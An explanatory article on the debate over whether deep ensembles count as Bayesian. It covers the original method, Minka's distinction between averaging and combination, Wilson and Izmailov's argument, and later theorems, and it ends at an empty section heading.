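# Are deep ensembles Bayesian? The debate over Balaji Lakshminarayanan's method

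## What deep ensembles are and why their authors called them non-Bayesian

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks with the same design and task, each trained separately from its own random starting weights. Its prediction is the unweighted average of the probabilities that the networks assign to each possible answer. It is meant to estimate predictive uncertainty, which is how much a model's answer on a new input can be trusted. Single networks do this poorly and tend to be overconfident, so that answers to which they assign 99% probability are wrong far more than 1% of the time.

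Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, all at DeepMind, proposed deep ensembles in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, which they presented at a workshop on Bayesian deep learning in 2016 and at a conference in 2017. They described the method as a non-Bayesian alternative to Bayesian neural networks, then the leading approach to estimating uncertainty. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) replied in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that deep ensembles approximate Bayesian averaging. The label is still disputed. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) classes them as a type of Bayesian neural network.

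### The recipe

A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to lower a loss, which measures how bad the predictions on the training examples are. The recipe first requires this loss to be a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule grades a probability forecast against the outcome, and it is proper if only forecasting the true probability gives the best expected score. Log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, is proper. If an event happens 70% of the time, a forecast of 0.7 has an average log loss of 0.61, while a forecast of 0.99 has an average log loss of 1.39. Most classifiers are already trained on log loss, so they meet this requirement without any change.

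Regression, where the answer is a number, needs a small modification. The usual squared-error loss trains a network to output one number with no indication of spread. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues instead have each network output a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and they score the pair with the log loss of a Gaussian distribution:

$$-\log p(y|x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

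A larger predicted variance shrinks the second term but raises the first, so the loss is lowest when the variance matches the typical squared error. A simpler method is to train several networks on squared error and estimate the uncertainty from how much their predictions differ. On a dataset of songs and their release years, this method's 80% prediction intervals contained only 20% of the test observations.

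The next step is to train $M$ networks, five by default. Each starts from its own random weights and goes through the whole training set in its own random order. The networks never interact, so they can train in parallel. Older ensemble methods such as bagging train each member on a random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used all the data for every member because deep networks usually improve with more of it, and they found that random starting weights and random ordering made the members different enough.

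The method can also include adversarial training, which aims to smooth the predictions around each training example. This step copies each example, shifts every input value in the copy slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and trains the network on both versions with the same correct answer. Adversarial training was a core part of the method in the 2016 version of the paper but optional in the 2017 version. The change was justified, because adversarial training helped on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) but did little on photographs of house numbers and had no significant effect on the regression benchmarks, where the reported ensembles did not use it.

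Finally, the ensemble averages its members' predictions with equal weight. Writing $w_m$ for the trained weights of network $m$, the prediction for an input $x$ is

$$p(y|x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y|x, w_m)$$

In regression this average is a mixture of $M$ Gaussians, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance. Its variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means, so disagreement between members increases the predicted uncertainty. For example, two networks that predict 1 and 3, each with variance 1, combine to give a prediction of 2 with variance 2.

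### Bayesian prediction

Ordinary training looks for one good setting of the weights. A Bayesian neural network works with a probability distribution over all settings. It starts from a prior $p(w)$, which describes how plausible each setting is before any data arrive. The training data $D$ turn the prior into a posterior by Bayes' rule: $p(w|D)$ is proportional to $p(D|w)\,p(w)$, so a setting gains probability to the extent that it makes the observed data likely. The network then predicts with the Bayesian model average, in which every setting contributes in proportion to its posterior probability:

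$$p(y|x,D) = \int p(y|x,w)\,p(w|D)\,dw$$

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, described this integral as an ensemble of infinitely many networks. (Charles Blundell went on to co-write the deep ensembles paper.) Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of practical size. The standard way round is a Monte Carlo estimate: draw $S$ settings $w_1, \dots, w_S$ from the posterior and average their predictions,

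$$p(y|x,D) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y|x,w_s), \qquad w_s \sim p(w|D)$$

This is the deep-ensemble formula except for the last condition, that the weights are random draws from the posterior. In a deep ensemble, the weights are the end points of training runs, which are designed to reach low loss rather than to sample settings in proportion to their probability. Much of the later argument is about how much that difference matters.

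Drawing from the posterior is hard, so researchers use several approximations. Variational inference takes a simpler family of distributions, usually Gaussians around one solution, and finds the member closest to the posterior. MC-dropout, introduced in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015), randomly switches off units of a single trained network at prediction time and averages the outputs over many passes. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) simulates a particle sliding over a landscape whose shape is set by the posterior density, and in the limit of a long run its positions are exact draws from the posterior. HMC is the most faithful of these methods, but it requires by far the most computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) report that one draw can take tens of thousands of passes through the training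 data.

### Reasons for the label

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' case was partly practical. Bayesian networks required substantial changes to the training procedure, ran slowly and were awkward to implement. The computationally feasible approximations also had known biases. Variational methods typically understate the posterior's uncertainty, while expectation propagation typically overstates it.

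Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' second worry was about priors. It is hard to have a well-founded belief about one weight among millions, so researchers tend to choose priors for mathematical convenience, and the paper pointed to earlier work in which such priors had led to unreasonable uncertainties. It added that even the exact posterior might fail on data unlike anything in the training set. But Blundell and colleagues note that weight decay, the common penalty on large weights, is equivalent to a Gaussian prior, and that training with it looks for the weights of highest posterior density (the MAP solution). An ensemble whose members train with weight decay therefore also has a prior chosen for convenience, so the worry about priors applies to it as well as to Bayesian networks.

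Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also gave a conceptual reason, separate from these advantages, for calling deep ensembles non-Bayesian. Bayesian model averaging, they wrote, assumes that the true model is among the candidates and looks for the single best one in a "soft manner". Ensembles instead combine models into a more powerful one, so they should do better when the true model is not among the candidates. They suggested that MC-dropout, despite its Bayesian derivation, also made more sense as model combination when users fix the dropout rate in advance, because any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the data.

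### Soft model selection and model combination

The distinction comes from a two-page note by Thomas Minka, *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, written in 2000 and revised as Minka (2002). Pedro Domingos had compared Bayesian averaging with other ways of pooling models, found that it performed worst, and suggested that it might be flawed. Minka replied that Domingos had used it for the wrong purpose. Bayesian averaging is "soft model selection". It assumes that exactly one hypothesis generated all the data, and it spreads its weight over several only while there is too little data to tell which one did.

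For example, suppose we start with two equally plausible hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads with probability 0.2 or with probability 0.8. In 100 tosses it lands heads 60 times. Each head is four times as likely under the second hypothesis, and each tail is four times as likely under the first, so the likelihood ratio is $4^{60}/4^{40} = 4^{20}$, or about $10^{12}$, in favour of the second. The Bayesian average therefore puts nearly all its weight on the second hypothesis and predicts heads with probability 0.8. A combination that gives weight 1/3 to the first hypothesis and 2/3 to the second predicts $0.2/3 + 1.6/3 = 0.6$, which matches the observed frequency.

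More data made the Bayesian average's prediction worse. After ten tosses with six heads, the ratio would have been only $4^2 = 16$ and the prediction about 0.76. If heads keep coming up 60% of the time, a forecast of 0.8 has an average log loss of 0.78 per toss, compared with 0.67 for the combination and 0.69 for always predicting one half. The arithmetic of the Bayesian average is correct, but it relies on the false assumption that one of the two hypotheses is true.

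In Minka's example, each of three overlapping circles is a hypothesis about which points belong to a class. The true class is the set of points inside at least two of the circles. An equal vote among the circles is always right, but as the training set grows, the Bayesian average puts more weight on one circle and becomes less accurate. This happens even if the hypotheses have error rates as close as 20% and 19.99%.

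It is less clear how far the distinction supports the non-Bayesian label. Deep ensembles do not fit their combination weights, which stay at $1/M$ whatever the data. Equal weights suit Minka's circles example, but in the coin example they give a forecast of 0.5, and reaching 0.6 would take unequal weights, which the 2017 method does not allow. Minka also did not present combination as incompatible with Bayesian methods. One can put a prior on the mixing weights and apply Bayes' rule to them, and in the coin example the posterior would then settle near 1/3 and 2/3. The two predictions differ because they rest on different sets of hypotheses, and a Bayesian can use either set.

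Neural networks may also not resemble the two-hypothesis coin. The University of Edinburgh's course notes *Ensembles and model combination* explain that Bayesian averaging helps when a model is sensible but there are too few data to pin it down, and that it cannot build a sophisticated model out of simple pieces. A large network is usually in the first situation, because many different settings of its weights fit the training data about equally well. An average over networks could then represent uncertainty about which one is right, or it could exploit a combination that none of them matches alone. In the talk *Bayesian Model Averaging is not Model Combination*, Masegosa asked which of these deep ensembles do and argued that the answer depends heavily on whether the model is wrong.

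### The 2017 results

The main comparison with Bayesian methods used small networks with one hidden layer, trained for 40 epochs (passes through the data) on ten regression datasets. On Energy, which has 768 examples about the energy efficiency of buildings, a deep ensemble of five networks had a log loss of 1.38, better than MC-dropout's 1.99. This was one of the larger gaps, and the two methods were about equal on several other datasets. The ensemble did worse on Energy by root-mean-square error, which measures only the accuracy of the central prediction, scoring 2.09 against 1.66. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attributed this to their loss, which trains the mean and the variance together and does not minimise squared error directly.

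A single network with a learned variance already scored 1.61, according to their appendix, so more than half of the improvement over MC-dropout came from the loss function and the rest from averaging.

The dropout score of 1.99 also understated how well the method could perform. It came from Gal and Ghahramani, who had cut training short to match the running time of a competing method and reported in a later footnote that longer training improved the results considerably. Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, trained the same kind of dropout network for 4,000 epochs and tuned its settings on held-out data. The network then beat the ensemble's published figures on both measures.

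| Method on Energy | Log loss | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Five networks trained on squared error | 9.54 | 1.61 |
| One network with learned variance | 1.61 | 2.11 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 1.38 | 2.09 |
| MC-dropout, Gal and Ghahramani | 1.99 | 1.66 |
| MC-dropout trained to convergence, Mukhoti and colleagues | 1.72 | 1.08 |
| MC-dropout also tuned, Mukhoti and colleagues | 1.21 | 0.54 |

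That does not reverse the conclusion, since the ensemble was trained for only 40 epochs and might also have improved with longer training. But it does mean that the Energy result is no longer a fair ranking of the two methods.

Ensembles did better in the classification experiments, beating MC-dropout on handwritten digits and house numbers. When networks trained on digits were shown letters, which they had no correct label for, the ensemble became less confident as networks were added, while MC-dropout stayed highly confident about some of the letters. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, a single network's top prediction was wrong 22.2% of the time, compared with 19.1% for an ensemble of five. The comparison is only with a single network, so it shows the value of averaging and has no bearing on whether ensembles are Bayesian.

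In the reviews NIPS published in 2017, two reviewers raised objections that the paper's results did not settle. One thought it unfair to match the number of networks against the number of dropout passes, because an extra pass takes far less computation than training an extra network, though the reviewer noted that even smaller ensembles performed better. The other considered it a drawback that the approach "comes without mathematical framework and guarantees".

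Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found their method interesting partly because it had no Bayesian derivation. In the 2016 version of their paper, they wrote that Bayesian researchers might be surprised to see a "non-Bayesian (yet probabilistic) approach" match the results of Bayesian neural networks. They hoped the community would "think about hybrid approaches (e.g. using non-Bayesian approaches such as ensembles)".

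The scores don't show whether deep ensembles are non-Bayesian. The losing methods only approximate the Bayesian model average, and they may have scored poorly because they approximate it badly. If MC-dropout is far from the average and the average predicts well, a method that comes closer to it will also beat MC-dropout, whatever its inventors call it. Log loss on test data measures how well forecasts match outcomes, not how well they match the Bayesian forecast. Izmailov and colleagues also note that strong benchmark performance does not imply an accurate approximation of the Bayesian average. Testing that accuracy requires a close estimate of the average, and to their knowledge nobody had compared any of the popular approximations with one on networks and datasets of practical size before their own HMC runs in 2021.

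## Wilson and Izmailov's argument that deep ensembles approximate Bayesian averaging

In their 2020 paper, Wilson and Izmailov judge a method by what it computes, not by how its inventors derived it. They argue that a Bayesian method predicts by averaging over settings of the weights, and that only the average has to be accurate, so the settings need not be random draws from the posterior. If there is only enough compute for a few settings, those should have high posterior density and give different predictions. Training a network several times from different starting weights finds such settings, so they conclude that a deep ensemble approximates the Bayesian model average. Their 2021 essay, *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, restates the argument and answers nine objections to it.

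### Averaging as the mark of a Bayesian method

Wilson (2019) gave an early version of the argument in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*. He wrote that the distinguishing property of a Bayesian approach is averaging over weights, "not the prior, or Bayes rule". Training a single network with weight decay involves both a prior and Bayes' rule, but Wilson called it "not at all Bayesian" because it relies on a single setting of the weights. He also described such training as approximate inference with a point mass, a distribution that puts all its probability on one setting. A deep ensemble uses several point masses instead of one.

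A NeurIPS reviewer of Wilson and Izmailov's paper objected that there are many ways to average models and that it isn't useful to call them all Bayesian. The objection is fair, since bagging also averages over networks. The reviewer preferred a narrower definition from the paper's own supplement, which requires weighting the average by the posterior. By that definition, a deep ensemble approximates Bayesian averaging only if its equal weights are close to posterior weights, and much of the dispute is about whether they are.

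### Choosing points for an integral

The Bayesian model average is an integral, and random sampling is only one way to estimate an integral. One can also estimate the area under a curve by measuring its height at chosen points and using each height for the stretch of curve around it. Wilson and Izmailov apply the same idea to network weights. They say researchers usually have the compute to evaluate about 10 to 100 settings of the weights. With so few, random draws are wasteful, because some may have low density and others may repeat a function already in the average.

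The 2020 paper gives an example in which a few exact draws estimate a distribution's mean poorly. For a Gaussian in 10 million dimensions, centred on zero with variance 1 in each dimension, the average of ten draws lies about $\sqrt{10^7/10} = 1{,}000$ units from the true mean. Wilson and Izmailov use this to defend sampling from an artificially narrowed posterior. In the extreme case, the narrowed distribution is a single point at the peak, which matches the true mean exactly.

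But this depends on which quantity is being averaged. For example, the average squared distance from the centre is 10 million, which a single random draw matches almost exactly, while the peak gives zero. A network's prediction is a complicated function of its weights, so the prediction at the peak of a basin is close to the basin's average only if predictions vary little around the peak.

If they do vary little, the integral becomes a simple sum. Let $\pi_k$ be the posterior mass of basin $k$, meaning the total posterior probability of all the settings in it, and let $w_k$ be the solution that training finds there. Then

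$$p(y|x,D) \approx \sum_k \pi_k\, p(y|x,w_k)$$

A deep ensemble of $M$ networks, $n_k$ of which end up in basin $k$, predicts

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{M}\, p(y|x,w_k)$$

The two agree if the share of training runs that end in each basin matches its posterior mass.

### What separate training runs find

The argument depends on separate training runs finding different functions. Some of the best evidence that they do comes from a paper co-written by Lakshminarayanan, who had called deep ensembles non-Bayesian. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and on two more complex datasets, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet. They compared the solutions from separate runs with weight settings near a single run's solution. They found these nearby settings by taking steps in random directions, applying dropout,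 or sampling from one of two kinds of Gaussian fitted to the weights late in training.

Separate training runs reached similar accuracy, but their weight vectors were almost at right angles and their predicted labels differed on many images. Weight settings near a solution mostly repeated its predictions, and those that disagreed with it more were less accurate. The advantage of separate runs was larger on harder datasets and with more powerful networks.

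Fort and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. They measured how much the predicted probabilities of five networks diverged, where zero means identical predictions. The divergence was 0.384 for separate runs, 0.155 for steps in random directions, and 0.087 and 0.034 for the two Gaussians. Variational inference usually fits a Gaussian around one solution, so these results suggest that it would miss much of the divergence that should increase a model's uncertainty. Separate runs also gave more varied functions than cyclical stochastic-gradient MCMC, a sampler designed to move between modes.

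These experiments measure variety but not posterior mass. Fort and colleagues use "mode" to mean a distinct function, which need not be a peak of the posterior. They also confirmed earlier findings that curved paths of low loss connect separate solutions, and that the function changes along the path. Parameter settings on these paths also have posterior mass, but an ensemble leaves them out.

### The toy regression

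Wilson and Izmailov tested their claim on a problem small enough to run HMC on. The network had three hidden layers of ten units each, and the 120 training points were generated by adding noise to the output of a random network of the same design. They compared an ensemble of 50 networks with a variational method that fitted a single Gaussian and treated the weights as independent.

The reference in the 2020 paper combined 200 HMC chains. Each chain started from a network after 3,000 steps of ordinary training and ran for 2,000 HMC steps. Wilson and Izmailov compared predictions using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The ensemble's distance from the reference fell quickly as they added members. The variational method's distance hardly changed as they drew more samples, and its predictions were far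 too confident in the gaps between clusters of data.

The 2021 essay repeats the comparison with a different reference of 10 chains with 500 samples each. This appears to be a new run, because its settings follow guidelines from the 2021 HMC study by Izmailov and colleagues. The two methods ranked in the same order.

The reviewer who wanted a narrower definition of "Bayesian" also doubted the 200-chain experiment. Each chain started from a trained network, which is much like a member of a deep ensemble, so the reference and the ensemble might agree only because the chains had not moved far from their starting points. The reviewer asked for evidence that the chains had converged and found none in the authors' response.

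Another problem was that the fitted models assumed a spread of weights 100 times larger, and noise five times smaller, than those used to generate the data. All the methods shared these assumptions, so the comparison was consistent. But a broad prior and little noise may produce many separate, narrow solutions, which would favor an ensemble.

The reviewer added that the natural comparison for the 50 networks was an ensemble of variational approximations, not a single one. The experiment therefore supports using many basins over one more strongly than it supports using point masses over Gaussians.

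### MultiSWAG

If predictions do vary within a basin, one can improve a deep ensemble by sampling inside each basin as well. Wilson and Izmailov proposed a method for this called MultiSWAG. It builds on SWAG, which Maddox and colleagues introduced in 2019 and which fits a Gaussian to the weights that a training run passes through in its later epochs. MultiSWAG repeats this from $M$ random starts and mixes the Gaussians with equal weight:

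$$p(w|D) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathcal{N}(w;\, \mu_m, \Sigma_m)$$

Wilson and Izmailov drew 20 networks from each Gaussian, so ten training runs gave an ensemble of 200. This ensemble takes no longer to train than ten ordinary members, but prediction needs 20 times as much computation. When that is too slow, their alternative, MultiSWA, uses only the mean of each Gaussian.

The combination was not entirely new. Fort and colleagues had already sampled around each member of an ensemble, which helped, though separate runs helped more. Another reviewer noted that Maddox and colleagues had tested an ensemble of three SWAG models. Still, MultiSWAG shows that the Bayesian interpretation is useful in practice for finding what a deep ensemble leaves out and how to add it. The 2026 paper *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* builds on the idea by starting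 a sampler from each member of a deep ensemble to explore the surrounding basin.

MultiSWAG is in some tension with the claim that predictions hardly vary within a basin, because less variation leaves less to gain from sampling there. Wilson and Izmailov reported that MultiSWAG beat deep ensembles on corrupted images, which suggests that one point per basin misses something. MultiSWA also beat deep ensembles, so part of the gain came from choosing a better point in each basin.

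### An example with two basins

This hypothetical example shows when an ensemble comes closer to the Bayesian average than a method that explores one basin. Suppose the posterior has two basins. Networks in the larger one give an event a probability of 0.9, and networks in the smaller one give it 0.3. The ensemble has one member in each basin, and the one-basin method explores only the larger.

| Posterior masses | Exact average | Ensemble (error) | One-basin method (error) |
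|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.60 (0.06) | 0.90 (0.24) |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.60 (0.15) | 0.90 (0.15) |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.60 (0.18) | 0.90 (0.12) |

If the larger basin has mass $\pi$, the exact average is $0.3 + 0.6\pi$. The ensemble's error is then $0.6(\pi - 0.5)$ and the one-basin method's error is $0.6(1-\pi)$, so the ensemble is closer to the exact average only when $\pi$ is below 0.75. Changing the predictions 0.9 and 0.3 would change the size of both errors but not this threshold.

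The example is unfavorable to ensembles. The one-basin method might have landed in the smaller basin, in which case the ensemble would always be closer. A larger ensemble could also do better. With masses of 0.8 and 0.2, ten members split eight to two would give exactly 0.78. Real networks also have many basins, so a single one is less likely to hold three quarters of the mass. However, many of these basins are copies of each other, because swapping two hidden units and their connections changes the weights but not the function. The relevant quantity is therefore the total mass of all the basins that give the same predictions.

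### Equal weights

One objection is that deep ensembles weight their members equally. Wilson and Izmailov reply in the essay that it is "absurd" to require unequal weights if one thinks of the task as numerical integration. This is hard to accept, because a point's weight in numerical integration normally reflects how much of the integral it represents. In the two-basin example, the correct weights are the posterior masses. Bayesian quadrature, which the essay cites as an alternative to random sampling, computes a separate weight for each point.

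They also reply that the members should have nearly equal posterior weights anyway, because their losses are very similar and the posterior has a similar shape around each of them. But researchers usually report the loss as an average per training example, whereas the posterior depends on the sum. With 50,000 examples, a difference of 0.001 in average log loss makes the data $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, times as likely under one solution as under the other. The weight also depends on the volume of the basin around each solution, and a basin that is 1% wider in each of 10,000 directions has about $10^{43}$ times the volume. These effects could cancel out, but similar losses are no reason to expect that.

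Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020), in *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations*, studied the same problem in samplers that get stuck in different modes. They write that equal weighting "is not in general justified" and that its results can depend strongly on the starting points. In one of their simulations, half the data cluster around 10 and half around −10, but the model allows only one centre. The posterior has two nearly symmetrical peaks, yet with 100 data points almost all of its mass is on one of them, so the exact Bayesian average describes only half the data. Yao and colleagues instead chose the weights that predicted best, which were 0.52 and 0.48. Equal weights would therefore have predicted much better than the Bayesian average while approximating it badly.

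Equal weights would be right if training reached each basin with a probability close to its mass. Wilson argues that training finds flat regions easily partly because they take up more volume. Training would then favour basins with more mass, but not necessarily in proportion to that mass. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice*, published in 2025, warns that runs may reach the same mode twice, or reach modes with very different posterior probabilities.

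### Priors, MAP solutions and convergence

Another objection is that deep ensembles have no prior. Wilson and Izmailov reply that the members are MAP solutions, which involve one. This is correct for networks trained with weight decay. Without it, training maximises the likelihood alone, which amounts to a flat prior. In either case the prior affects only where the solutions lie, whereas in a full Bayesian average it would also affect how much each one counts.

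Critics also object that an ensemble contains only MAP solutions. Wilson and Izmailov answer that if several MAP solutions approximate the Bayesian average better than a Gaussian around one solution does, it would be odd to call only the Gaussian Bayesian. But an ensemble of point solutions omits the uncertainty around each one, and if there is only one solution, it omits all the uncertainty. In linear regression with a Gaussian prior, every run finds the same line, so the members agree even when the data are scarce. Wilson and Izmailov concede that deep ensembles are often a silly choice for such models, but they say neural networks have many more modes than retraining will ever find.

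Adding members to an ensemble does not generally make it converge to the exact posterior, and there are now mathematical results on this. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, a 2025 paper on forecasting El Niño, concludes that deep ensembles approximate a Bayesian average but are not Bayesian "in the classical sense" because they lack this convergence. Against this objection, Wilson and Izmailov argue that drawing more samples from a Gaussian approximation in variational inference does not lead to the exact posterior either, yet people call variational inference Bayesian.

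They are right that this is a double standard. But variational inference, unlike the ordinary ensemble recipe, has an explicit objective that measures the gap to the posterior, so a more flexible family of distributions can narrow that gap. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a 2026 survey, still says that deep ensembles lack the formal justification of variational and sampling methods, although it cites later work that connects them more rigorously to Bayesian inference.

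### Do the members collapse onto one solution?

Wilson and Izmailov accept Minka's distinction between Bayesian averaging and model combination, but they argue that deep ensembles approximate Bayesian averaging. The members all have the same design and maximise the same posterior, so Wilson and Izmailov expect them to collapse onto one solution as data accumulate, just as the posterior does.

This holds if every run finds the best hypothesis, or one that makes the same predictions. It can fail if runs stay in different local optima. For example, half the runs might end in an optimum whose average log loss is 0.001 worse than the best. With a million examples, the likelihood ratio against that optimum is $e^{1000}$, so it has practically no weight in the Bayesian average unless its basin is enormously wider. The ensemble would still give it a weight of one half, like someone who kept averaging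 the two coin hypotheses after a million tosses.

Which of these happens depends on the network and the data. A large network with plenty of data might learn nearly the same function from every initialization, and collapse would then be desirable. In Fort and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the runs still disagreed, so the ensembles had not collapsed. They did not test whether the posterior had concentrated further.

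Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, accept that the same ensemble can be interpreted as Bayesian averaging or as model combination, but they argue that the interpretation matters once someone changes how much weight each network gets. If two of three networks make the same mistakes, it can make sense for a combination to give the third extra weight, even if it fits the data slightly worse, because its errors cancel those of the others. Bayesian weights ignore such interactions because each depends only on that network's own posterior probability. They grant that the large-data argument may matter little for networks so flexible that the best single one is already close to optimal.

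### "Bayesian" as a matter of degree

Many of the essay's replies rely on the claim that approximate methods are more or less Bayesian depending on how closely they match the exact Bayesian prediction. No method for practical networks is exact, so none is fully Bayesian. Wilson and Izmailov place deep ensembles closer to the ideal than variational inference with independent weights, or the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian at the peak of one solution. They conclude that if ensembles are closer to the Bayesian average than the methods they outperform, their success is not evidence against Bayesian averaging. This conclusion is sound whether or not one calls ensembles Bayesian.

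However, a method has no fixed place on this spectrum. In the two-basin example, the order of the methods reverses when the larger basin's mass passes 0.75. The spectrum is also hard to reconcile with the idea that averaging is what makes a method Bayesian. A single network trained to copy the predictions of a long HMC run would be close to the Bayesian end, even though it does no averaging when it predicts. One exact draw from the posterior could be far from that end.

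Ordinary training is also on the spectrum, as an approximation with a single point mass, so "Bayesian" no longer divides methods into two groups. One method can still be more Bayesian than another for a particular network, prior and dataset, but showing this requires measurement. Wilson and Izmailov seem content with this. In the 2020 paper they asked who would decide what counts as Bayesian and suggested that the term should have "an evolving definition".

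A more Bayesian method in this sense does not always predict better. Wilson and Izmailov acknowledge in the essay that deep ensembles can generalise better than exact Bayesian averaging when the test data come from a slightly different distribution than the training data.

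## What the mathematics shows about deep ensembles and the posterior

Wilson and Izmailov supported their argument with intuition and a toy regression, not a theorem. Other researchers have proved theorems but drawn conclusions that sound contradictory. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) concluded in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* that deep ensembles are not Bayesian in any accepted sense. Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang concluded in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* that the ensembles perform exact Bayesian averaging. The two papers differ on whether one may choose the prior after seeing the data.

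### Point masses at MAP solutions

Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, wrote down a set of assumptions from which the ensemble formula follows. Their model is a regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior on the weights, so each network trained with weight decay ends at a local MAP solution $w_m$. They then replace the posterior with equal point masses at these solutions:

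$$p(w|D) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\delta(w-w_m)$$

Substituting this into the Bayesian model average gives the deep-ensemble prediction exactly.

The derivation is correct, but it does not bound the error of the replacement. The same substitution would work for any $M$ settings of the weights, including untrained ones. Variational inference could not have selected these point masses, because it minimises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is infinite between a set of points and a continuous posterior. Hoffmann and Elster themselves call the replacement a "crude approximation".

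Widening each ensemble member from a single point in weight space into a Gaussian after training improves the approximation to the posterior. If only the last layer's weights are treated as random, a formula gives the widths, so the method works on an already trained ensemble. The average prediction stays the same, but the uncertainty about the underlying curve grows. This increase matters less for predicting a new observation when measurement noise accounts for most of the uncertainty.

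### What happens as members are added

Wild and colleagues studied where the points end up. They start from an objective for a whole distribution $Q$ over weights, which is the average loss plus a penalty for leaving the prior:

$$L(Q) = \int \ell(w)\,dQ(w) + \lambda\, \mathcal{D}(Q,P)$$

Here $\ell$ is the training loss, $P$ is a prior fixed in advance, $\mathcal{D}$ measures how far $Q$ is from $P$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\ell$ is the total log loss on the training data, $\mathcal{D}$ is the KL divergence and $\lambda = 1$, only the posterior minimises $L$. If $\lambda = 0$, there is no penalty, and gradient descent on $L$ trains each network independently of the others, as in a deep ensemble.

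Their first theorem gives the result of this training. Let $R_k$ be the set of starting weights from which descent leads to the local minimum $m_k$, and let $Q_0(R_k)$ be the probability that a random start falls in that set. As the number of members grows, the prediction of a fully trained ensemble approaches

$$\sum_k Q_0(R_k)\, p(y|x,m_k)$$

Wilson and Izmailov's version of the integral weights each basin by its posterior mass $\pi_k$, whereas a deep ensemble weights it by how often training starts there. The posterior does not depend on how the networks are initialised, so the two weights need not agree. In the earlier example with two basins, suppose half of the training runs start in each basin. As members are added, the ensemble's prediction approaches 0.60, even if the posterior masses are 0.8 and 0.2 and the exact average is 0.78.

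The theorem assumes separate local minima and smooth descent without the randomness of small training batches. In real networks, the minima usually form continuous sets, but Wild and colleagues argue that the dependence on initialisation remains.

They conclude that a deep ensemble is not "a Bayesian procedure in any commonly accepted sense of the word". This claim goes further than their theorem, which shows that deep ensembles do not converge to the posterior in general. An ensemble could still be close to the posterior for a particular network and dataset. Common variational and Laplace approximations do not converge to the posterior either, as Wilson and Izmailov had pointed out.

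### Noise and repulsion

The KL penalty has two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,P) = \int q(w)\log q(w)\,dw - \int q(w)\log p(w)\,dw$$

The first integral is the negative entropy of $Q$, which is lower when $Q$ is more spread out. The second favours weights that the prior makes plausible, which ordinary weight decay already does. An ensemble trained with weight decay therefore lacks only the entropy term, and without it nothing stops all the members in a basin from converging to the same point.

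One can supply the missing term by adding random noise to each training step. With step size $\epsilon$ and a fresh standard Gaussian draw $\xi$, the update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \epsilon \nabla \log p(w|D) + \sqrt{2\epsilon}\,\xi$$

This is Langevin sampling. Wild and colleagues call a set of such runs a deep Langevin ensemble. With small steps and enough time, each member becomes a draw from the posterior without interacting with the others.

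D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, used repulsion between members instead of noise. If $\rho$ is the density of the members in weight space, the update becomes

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \epsilon\left(\nabla \log p(w_i|D) - \nabla \log \rho(w_i)\right)$$

The first gradient pulls a member towards high posterior density, and the second pushes it out of crowded regions. The two cancel when the members have the same density as the posterior. For example, if the posterior is a single Gaussian, plain training puts every member at its peak, whereas repulsion spreads them out until they match the Gaussian.

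In practice, the method has to estimate $\rho$ from the members, for instance by placing a smooth bump on each one. The estimate becomes exact only as the number of members goes to infinity, so the convergence guarantee holds only in that limit.

Another weakness of repulsion between weights is that two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also built versions that push apart the networks' outputs on a batch of training inputs. In a one-dimensional regression, these versions became uncertain in the gap between two clusters of data, as HMC did, while plain ensembles and those with repulsion between weights did not.

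Wild and colleagues also combined noise with repulsion, but their repulsion comes from a second penalty added to the KL divergence. They proved that this method converges to the minimum of its objective. That minimum is generally not the ordinary posterior, so convergence alone does not make a method Bayesian in the usual sense.

### Did the corrections improve predictions?

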